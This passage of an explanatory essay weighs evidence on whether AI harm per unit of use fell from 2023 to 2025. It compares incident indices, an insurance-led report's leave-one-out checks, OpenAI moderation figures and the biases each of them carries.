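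The chatbot estimate and the AI Incident Database both relied on OpenAI. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* treats the incident databases as supporting its finding that total harm rose. Its software estimated that the AI Incident Database's entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, up from two the year before. Almost all of these came from two entries, one of which was about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

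In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report led by an AI insurance company, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) combined public incidents, lawsuits and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic into one index, and several measures of AI use into another. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting level and the usage index to 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. They recalculated this ratio leaving out each source and each pair of sources in turn, and it still fell in 44 of 45 versions.

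That test makes it unlikely that one faulty source produced the result, but it does not rule out an error that most of the sources share. Trout and colleagues suspect that individual incidents attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. An 80% fall in the share of incidents that became public would have lowered the ratio by 80% even if AI had not become any safer.

Agreement between measures is more convincing when their likely errors point in opposite directions. Public incidents per dollar that businesses spent on AI models fell by 91% from 2023 to 2025, while OpenAI's moderation figures, measured per ChatGPT message, fell by 12% from 2024 to 2025. News coverage probably makes the fall in the rate of harm look too large, whereas OpenAI's figures probably make it look too small, because a company that gets better at finding violations will record more of them.

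The two measures cover different periods and different problems, and the moderation figures include harm that the company prevented. Still, they are some evidence that problems per use fell, because the moderation figures fell despite an error that should have raised them. They are much weaker evidence that the fall was as large as 80%.

A survey could provide a similar check on OpenAI's figures about chatbots and self-harm. People might forget a conversation or be unwilling to discuss it, but those errors don't depend on how OpenAI chooses and grades its tests. If people who had turned to a chatbot in a crisis also described better responses in late 2025 than in 2024, the improvement OpenAI measured would be hard to dismiss as a product of its own tests.
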